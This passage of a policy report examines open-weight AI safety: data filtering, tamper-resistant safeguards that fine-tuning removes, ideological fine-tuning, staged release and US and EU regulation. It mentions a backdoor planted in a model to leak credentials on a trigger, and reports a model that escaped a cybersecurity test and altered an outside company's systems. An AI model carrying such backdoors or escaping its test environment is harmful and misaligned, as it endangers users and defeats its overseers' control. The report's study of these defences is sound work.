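The strictest version skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.42 percent of pre-training documents and 9.36 percent of documents in the final training stage, including a good deal of harmless biology. A milder version used both filtering stages on the final training data and removed only 4.96 percent of those documents. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss of ability outside biology with either version.

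The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects related to biological weapons, which serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The length of the options gives away some answers, so always choosing the longest one scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

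### What 300 million tokens of further training achieved

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them twice through a set of 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered subjects. The training used 305 million tokens, about 200 times as many as in the 1.5-million-token example, and took up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

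The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, because the articles did not contain it.

Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 cards, which would cost $180 at Runpod's price, so computing power was not the obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the shortage of good data may be a greater obstacle. The documents and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

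In Homeland Security Newswire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, saying that other methods could probably extract more from the models, so the tests give only a lower bound on the worst case.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information that a user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects largely prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. The practical danger may be limited, because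 a user who can find the right abstract can also read it without a model.

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by having another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and adding the results to the training data. This did not improve on filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

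Partial filtering may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text and halved the amount of text it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology scores. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* suggests a filter has to remove nearly everything on a subject, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

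### Filtering parts of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when only one sentence is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. An article on growing vegetables without soil might lose a few words about salmonella, but the model would still learn from the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

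The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

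Filtering also held up better than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. The largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model treated with unlearning to catch up with an unfiltered model. This advantage grew with model size. But with either method, the fine-tuning needed to catch up was a smaller share of the original training for larger models.

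The filtered models could still learn to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions, the best token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. A developer could therefore combine filtering with refusal training, so that if someone later removed the refusals, the model would have less hazardous knowledge to reveal.

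### Why filtering may not stop an ideological shift

Filtering has worked less well at preventing behavioural tendencies than at keeping out scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. Those teams' models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team fine-tuned versions of one of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant.

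They suggest the difference arises because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can show a propensity without precise knowledge. Their examples of propensities include "aligning with a particular set of principles", which closely fits a political ideology. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and they did not test it on politics.

Rathi and Radford give a related explanation for the difference between toxicity and medicine. A model trained without medical text can recognise medical terms as unfamiliar, but one trained without toxic text still learns the words used in toxic sentences, because those words also appear in harmless ones. The same is true of political words such as "tax", "border" and "police", which occur in many other kinds of writing, including crime novels and travel guides.

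Political text is common even by a narrow count. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measured the share of documents with a left or right lean in several public training collections:

| Collection | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 6.21% |
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 6.01% |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 4.51% |

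A developer could spare that much text, since the strict biology filter removed more. But the model would still learn political ideas from history, law and fiction. The political filter would also remove two to three times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, so it would not be neutral.

The fine-tuning data also supplies much of what an ideological shift needs. Teaching a model virology takes a large number of correct facts, whereas making it favour lower taxes only takes examples that repeatedly favour them. Another language model can write 1,000 such examples for $5 or less, while the biology dataset and its questions cost $200,000 or more. Mainstream politics therefore doesn't have the shortage of data that helps prevent a filtered model from learning biology.

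Filtering might still limit ideological generalisation, which seems to depend partly on associations from pre-training. A model trained on little political argument might learn the stance in the fine-tuning examples without extending it to other subjects. Researchers could test this by pre-training two models, one with political argument in its data and one without, and then fine-tuning both on the same economics answers.

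Filtering pretraining data could leave a model ignorant of a small extremist movement's doctrines and slogans, because the movement's writings are rare enough to remove. But a recruiter already has those writings and can put them in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. Filtering looks more promising against instructions for making weapons, which the recruiter may not have.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

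A model is tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive further training by someone else. Data filtering provides some tamper resistance by leaving little knowledge to recover. Other methods try to add it after pre-training, which would be far cheaper than starting again.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, an influential method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives it. The paper applied TAR to refusals and weapons knowledge, and described it as the first method to prove robust in its tests.

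TAR did much worse in later tests. Two other teams found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities, so O'Brien and colleagues decided against using it. Developers of tamper-resistance methods often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

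*TamperBench*, which the University of Waterloo announced in August, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Hossain and colleagues scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only versions that kept at least 90 percent of their original score on a general knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone does not protect a model.

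TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, while the original scored about 0.45. Few developers would accept that much loss of general knowledge for a safeguard that still failed.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of tests. Some helped in a deliberately weakened test that used little training and few harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, one defence reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such defences might therefore help an honest business whose training data contains a few bad examples, even though they don't stop a determined attacker.

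Defences that protect refusals would probably do little against an ideological shift, which can leave every refusal in place. A defence that slowed all further training could in principle slow political fine-tuning too. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) studies one such method, which rewrites the weights without changing the model's answers, so that training has to take smaller steps and therefore more of them. But the method would also slow a hospital or a law firm adapting the model for its own work, and that would remove one of the main reasons to publish weights.

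### Suppressing knowledge during pre-training

A newer approach combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most strongly medical documents from their pre-training data. At regular intervals during pre-training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

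They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
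| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression raised the number of tokens to about 20 times what document filtering alone achieved. Suppression barely affected how well the model predicted general text, although the model became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny by 2026 standards.

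The absolute numbers are much less impressive. Training a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, that would take about two minutes on an A100 and cost about 8 cents at Runpod's price. Glarou and Jaggi call these budgets small and note that every method they tested eventually failed. They pre-trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

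Filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, which probably improves quickly as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of research papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, which requires facts. The studies also differed in model size and subject, so neither number is a general limit on how much training a filtered model can withstand.

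Suppression has to happen during pre-training, so it can't fix a finished model. It also needs examples of what the model should not learn. For a political stance, those would be ordinary arguments for one side, and suppressing them would give the model a political slant before anyone fine-tuned it.

### Which measure affects what

The entries for stance in this table are mostly inferences, because the studies of these measures did not test it.

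| Measure | Political stance | Refusals | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Could measure the shift and the rate of extreme answers, but OpenAI's study did not cover them | Shows what the model will do without refusals, but doesn't protect them | Estimates how much an attacker could add or uncover, but doesn't prevent it |
| Data filtering | Probably little effect on the trained subject; might limit the spread to others | Doesn't protect them, but leaves less hazardous knowledge to reveal if they fail | Strongest evidence: resisted 305 million tokens in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but not information supplied in the prompt |
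| Safeguards added after pre-training | Probably none, unless the method slows all training | Some help against mild or accidental weakening; fail against determined attackers | Best methods last several hundred steps in outside tests |
| Suppression during pre-training | Would itself slant the model if aimed at one side's arguments | Not designed to protect them | About 20 times the resistance of document filtering in a 1-billion-parameter model, but only 2.09 million tokens |

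## Withholding, staging or regulating release

None of the technical measures tested so far reliably stops people from changing a published model's political slant. A developer can still keep the weights private or widen access in stages, and governments can regulate developers, the people who modify models and the companies that distribute them. Capable small models are already public, so these options differ greatly in what they can still prevent.

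### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a new model doesn't stop anyone from making a partisan chatbot, because people already have copies of models such as Llama-2-7B, whose ideological leaning Chen, He and colleagues shifted with as few as 100 examples. A propagandist who has to use an older model loses some quality, but probably not much, since larger models were only modestly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

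Withholding a model can delay access to a dangerous capability until another developer publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability, on which the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

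The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

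A model can be close to the leading models overall but further behind in one dangerous field. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, approached the performance of leading American models in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But when AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested its cyber skills, it performed significantly below the most recent leading models.

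These lags also depend on what developers choose to publish. They would grow if every leading open-weight developer withheld its best systems, as DeepSeek's policy now allows. A developer that withholds a model on its own may gain much less than four months, because a competitor can publish a similar one the next week. It gains no time if a similar model is already public.

How much a delay of a few months helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. Software companies can often fix a security flaw within weeks, so four months could prevent many attacks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. Biological defences take much longer to develop. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects defence against pandemic viruses to take years even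 in the best case. A four-month delay would do little against that danger unless other developers kept similar models private for much longer.

### Staged release and the case of Inkling

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can reverse every step except the last. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed this pattern.

Thinking Machines used parts of this approach for Inkling, its first model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on July 15 that the full weights were on Hugging Face and that customers could already fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's own service. The company released these weights at launch, after private tests but no public preview. It previewed a lighter version, Inkling-Small, publicly and withheld the weights until it had finished testing.

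Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company reached its decision by considering whether the model is safe and whether the rest of society is ready for it, for example because organisations have had time to repair their software. At each step, the company aims to choose the most open option the evidence supports. A model it holds back could become safe to publish later if defences improve.

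The company tested both Inkling models in three ways:

- Its own tests covered weapons and cyber skills, a broad set of other misuses, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and cyber skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
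- The company also carried out a worst-case fine-tuning study, as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss.

In the company's own tests, Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already pose. It also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation, or its ability to handle images and sound, would make harmful skills easier to use.

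Inkling was a fairly easy case. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's statement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models works if it is no more capable than they are, but gives much less guidance if it is well ahead of them. The company would then need evidence about absolute risk and society's defences.

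Political stance was not among the four areas that outside organisations tested. Thinking Machines may not regard a change of stance as a harm. It notes that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and considers the freedom to inspect and revise those assumptions and biases a benefit of open weights. Letting people change a model's politics is arguably one purpose of such a release.

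Staging also lets outsiders test a model before its weights are published, a step that can't be reversed. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and AISI and CAISI tested its cyber capabilities in between. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test but probably not for fixing a serious fault. Developers learn little from staging about people who intend to misuse the model, since those people can wait for the weights and leave no trace on the developer's service.

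### What a fine-tuning host can control

Hosted fine-tuning can serve as one of those stages, or as a permanent alternative to publishing the weights. The host can record who paid for a run, which examples they supplied and what they later asked the fine-tuned model. It can screen the examples and test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. If it finds misuse, it can close the account and delete the model.

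Logs help investigators after harm has occurred but don't prevent it. Screening can miss a slant, so tests of the finished model are more reliable. Revoking access is the strongest of these controls because it works even if the host discovers the problem months later.

All three depend on the host having the only copy of the original weights. If Tinker refuses to fine-tune Inkling on a customer's data, the customer can download Inkling and train it elsewhere. Hosted fine-tuning therefore restricts customers only while the model is closed or awaiting publication, and is just a convenience once the weights are public.

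A host can't tell a newspaper's political examples from a propagandist's, so informing customers would be more useful than rejecting their data. The host could ask the model a fixed set of political questions before and after each fine-tuning run and report the difference to the customer. This would warn a company that had unintentionally shifted its staff helpdesk model to the left, without letting the host decide which political views customers can train into their models.

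### The European threshold for modified models

European Union law places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most advanced class.

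The table compares these thresholds with the fine-tuning runs worked out earlier, each with 1,000 instruction pairs and three passes.

| Case | Threshold in operations | One run | Runs needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5 million |
| Same run, original figure unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 700,000 |
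| 70-billion-parameter run, original figure unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 8 million |

Reaching the Commission's threshold would take 5 million runs, which would cost $1.4 million at 28 cents each. The Commission set the threshold high on purpose so that most businesses could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Even if the threshold were a thousand times lower, a 28-cent ideological run would still fall below it by a factor of 5,000. A threshold low enough to include such a run would also cover almost every law firm or hospital that fine-tunes a model.

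Crossing the threshold would mainly require the modifier to document the changes and the new training data, and would not restrict the model's politics either. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a systemic-risk model to that extent must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission.

The original developer is easier to regulate. The Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Providers of less advanced models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

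The models in the political fine-tuning experiments fall well below that threshold. Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, one-fourteenth of the threshold. Even the illustrative trillion-parameter model, with 32 billion parameters active at a time, would need 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

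The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Its guidelines on who counts as a provider are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on options between fully open and fully closed models, concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of weights that nobody can take back once they are released.

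### American policy since 2024

The United States has repeatedly considered restricting open weights and has so far decided against it. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks but not to impose restrictions yet. In January 2025 the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, created an export control on the weights of advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but left out open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes.

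The Trump administration went further and promoted open weights. In August 2025, after OpenAI released gpt-oss, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban a year earlier, and that America now needed to offer the best open models for export. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported his comments.

Policy on closed models became stricter in 2026. A White House executive order issued on June 2 led to voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the reviews "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls.

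The administration then exempted open-weight models from these reviews, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on August 5. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check what the reviews cover or why the exemption exists.

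By November, the main concern in Washington was where a model came from. Two Republican House committee chairs urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. They also wanted more computing resources for American developers of open-weight models. A White House official told Reuters that "strong support" for open weights was the administration's long-standing policy.

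### What export controls can reach

A closed model's developer can cut off its users, so an export control can work quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. The department later allowed some trusted partners access.

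The order's legal basis is doubtful. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, recent regulations suggest that letting someone use a hosted model doesn't release the technology itself.

No order could have the same effect on weights people have already downloaded. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* gives this as the reason open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing. It adds that the Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce even the 2025 control on closed weights.

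A government could instead require an export licence before publication. But anyone in the world can download a public file, so the developer would have to check the identity of every recipient. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. The objection about misuse at home is especially strong for political fine-tuning, because an American who trains a model to influence American voters doesn't export anything.

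Khawam concludes that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Amodei would use them to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. This could slow the development of new models, but it can't stop people from fine-tuning existing ones on a single graphics card. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and focusing on the firms that provide access to models.

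Restrictions in one country may also affect which open-weight models people use more than how many people use them. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China's progress and would redirect the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. Almost everyone doing ideological fine-tuning would switch, because any competent small model is good enough for it.

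### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

The debut of Kimi K3, and reports that American officials might act against Chinese open-weight models, made the dispute public. On July 24, NVIDIA published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories. The later list in Microsoft's copy (2026) has more than 200, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but Anthropic did not sign.

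The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They acknowledge that developers lose control of the weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they consider prohibition the wrong response, arguing that defenders need comparable models and that outside researchers can find faults a closed developer might miss. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

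Amodei answered the following Monday that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because legitimate businesses are not the likely attackers. In addition to chip controls, he wants action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers) and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would take place before release and cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

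Both documents reject a ban and accept that developers lose control of published weights. The letter claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts that either is necessarily true and wants tests to settle such questions case by case. The most important practical disagreement is now whether a mandatory test counts as a premature restriction, and the letter doesn't say whether its signatories think it does.

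Each side has a commercial interest. Open-weight models increase demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a few large laboratories, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, but they don't show which side is right about biology or cyberattacks.

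Neither document discusses political stance or persuasion. Amodei's tests would probably not affect ideological fine-tuning, because they measure other things and because the small models that suffice for it would be exempt.

### Whether open models should face the same tests

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and has no model to sell, opposes both a ban and the American exemption. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. The exemption would spare that version a review that a closed model would face, even though publishing the weights makes any fault harder to correct.

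Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a common objection is that testing them is pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards. That is true, but a closed model's developer can cut off an offender. Worst-case fine-tuning answers the objection better because its result doesn't depend on the safeguards.

MacCarthy accepts that testing would have to be backed by a ban on models that fail. He thinks governments could enforce the ban because people download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run models on rented cloud servers, and American law can regulate both. His argument is more convincing for large models than for small ones, because most users of a trillion-parameter model have to rent the hardware, while an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick and runs on a home computer.

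Both MacCarthy and Amodei want China to take part, since testing in only one country would leave foreign models untested. They think limited cooperation is possible because neither government wants private groups to have biological weapons. A similar agreement on political stance is hard to imagine, because the two governments disagree about which political arguments are acceptable.

### Platforms, signatures and disclosure

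Hosting sites can act without a new law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests, as WXXI News reported, that they limit access to models trained for harmful purposes, but it warns that legitimate and malicious uses are hard to distinguish once weights are public. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep it available if platforms took altered models down. A political adapter is even easier to move to another site than a full model because its file is so small.

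Provenance checks, which establish where a file came from, protect people who don't want an altered model. A publisher can digitally sign the weights with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed even one weight. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend these checks in joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record an open risk for any model without a signature.

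They put provenance first because tests can miss hidden behaviour. Help Net Security cites an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter models, so that a certain trigger made it hand over a project's login credentials. Someone might be able to hide a political slant in the same way, so that it appeared only in answers about one election or candidate. A general questionnaire would probably miss it, but a signature check would show that the file had been changed.

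Signatures let a school or company that wants the developer's own version of a model check that it has it. They don't stop a propagandist, who can publish an altered model without a signature or sign it under a new name, and they don't reveal a slant that the original developer put there.

Disclosure rules could cover the organisations that use a model. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Officials had not yet settled on the plan or restricted Chinese AI companies.

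Kamińska and Klynina's comparison of Gemma versions suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its politics after fine-tuning. A more informative rule would require the operator of a public chatbot to disclose who altered the model and whether they trained it to favour a political position. Honest operators would comply, and authorities would have grounds to act against those caught hiding this information. Like labels on AI-generated messages, disclosure might not make the chatbot less persuasive.

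### Laws on what people do with a model

Rules on conduct apply to an act regardless of which model someone used. US federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence elections, including, in principle, money spent running a chatbot to do so. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish statements that encourage terrorism. Prosecutors in such cases don't have to prove that anyone fine-tuned a model or how much its answers changed.

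These laws avoid most of the problems with thresholds. They apply equally to a closed model with a partisan prompt, a 30-cent adapter and a person typing, and they don't restrict a newspaper's conservative assistant. They also work for small models that nobody can withdraw anymore.

Laws against misuse are hard to enforce. Investigators have to discover who operated the model, and if it ran on a private computer, there are no developer's logs to request. The operator may live abroad or have sold the chatbot to someone else. Courts may also have to decide who is responsible for a statement that no person wrote or read before the chatbot sent it. A criminal case also begins only after someone has acted, which is acceptable for a misleading leaflet but far too late for a biological attack. The case for controls before release is therefore stronger for dangerous capabilities than for political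 persuasion.

MacCarthy argues that a law can be useful even if determined offenders can break it. Governments prohibit copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though both involve files that people can copy endlessly, and he expects a ban on dangerous models to keep them away from ordinary companies and users. The comparison supports action against a few clearly defined models, but not against partisan ones, because the political arguments they produce are mostly lawful.

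### Who would decide which ideology is harmful

Any rule against ideological fine-tuning has to define what politics a model should have. A regulator could use the original model as the standard and penalise large shifts away from it, but this would protect the left-of-centre lean of most chat models and penalise a conservative newspaper for correcting it. The regulator could use the political centre instead, but officials would then have to define it, and it differs between countries.

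*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that government restrictions on open models are currently a greater risk than the models themselves. It says open models help prevent top-down control that could let a government interfere with access to information. Like the case for removing refusals, this argument is much stronger for political speech than for instructions for building weapons.

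American constitutional law may limit how the government can regulate the release of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the First Amendment, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. For example, in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and obtain prompt review by a court.

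A secret review process is a poor starting point for a licensing system of that kind. If the White House made its unpublished framework compulsory for open weights, developers and courts would have no public criteria to check a refusal against. An administration could then reject a model for its politics and cite security. MacCarthy, who supports government review, acknowledges that some people doubt whether the Trump administration would carry it out impartially.

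Tests of dangerous capability largely avoid this problem. A tester's politics don't affect whether a model can help a novice make a known virus, and testers with opposing politics could check each other's results. Testing for extremist persuasion is harder because governments disagree about who counts as an extremist. A rule written to remove neo-Nazi chatbots in one country could be used to remove a banned opposition party's chatbot in another, and a hosting site with users in both would have to choose which country's definition to apply.
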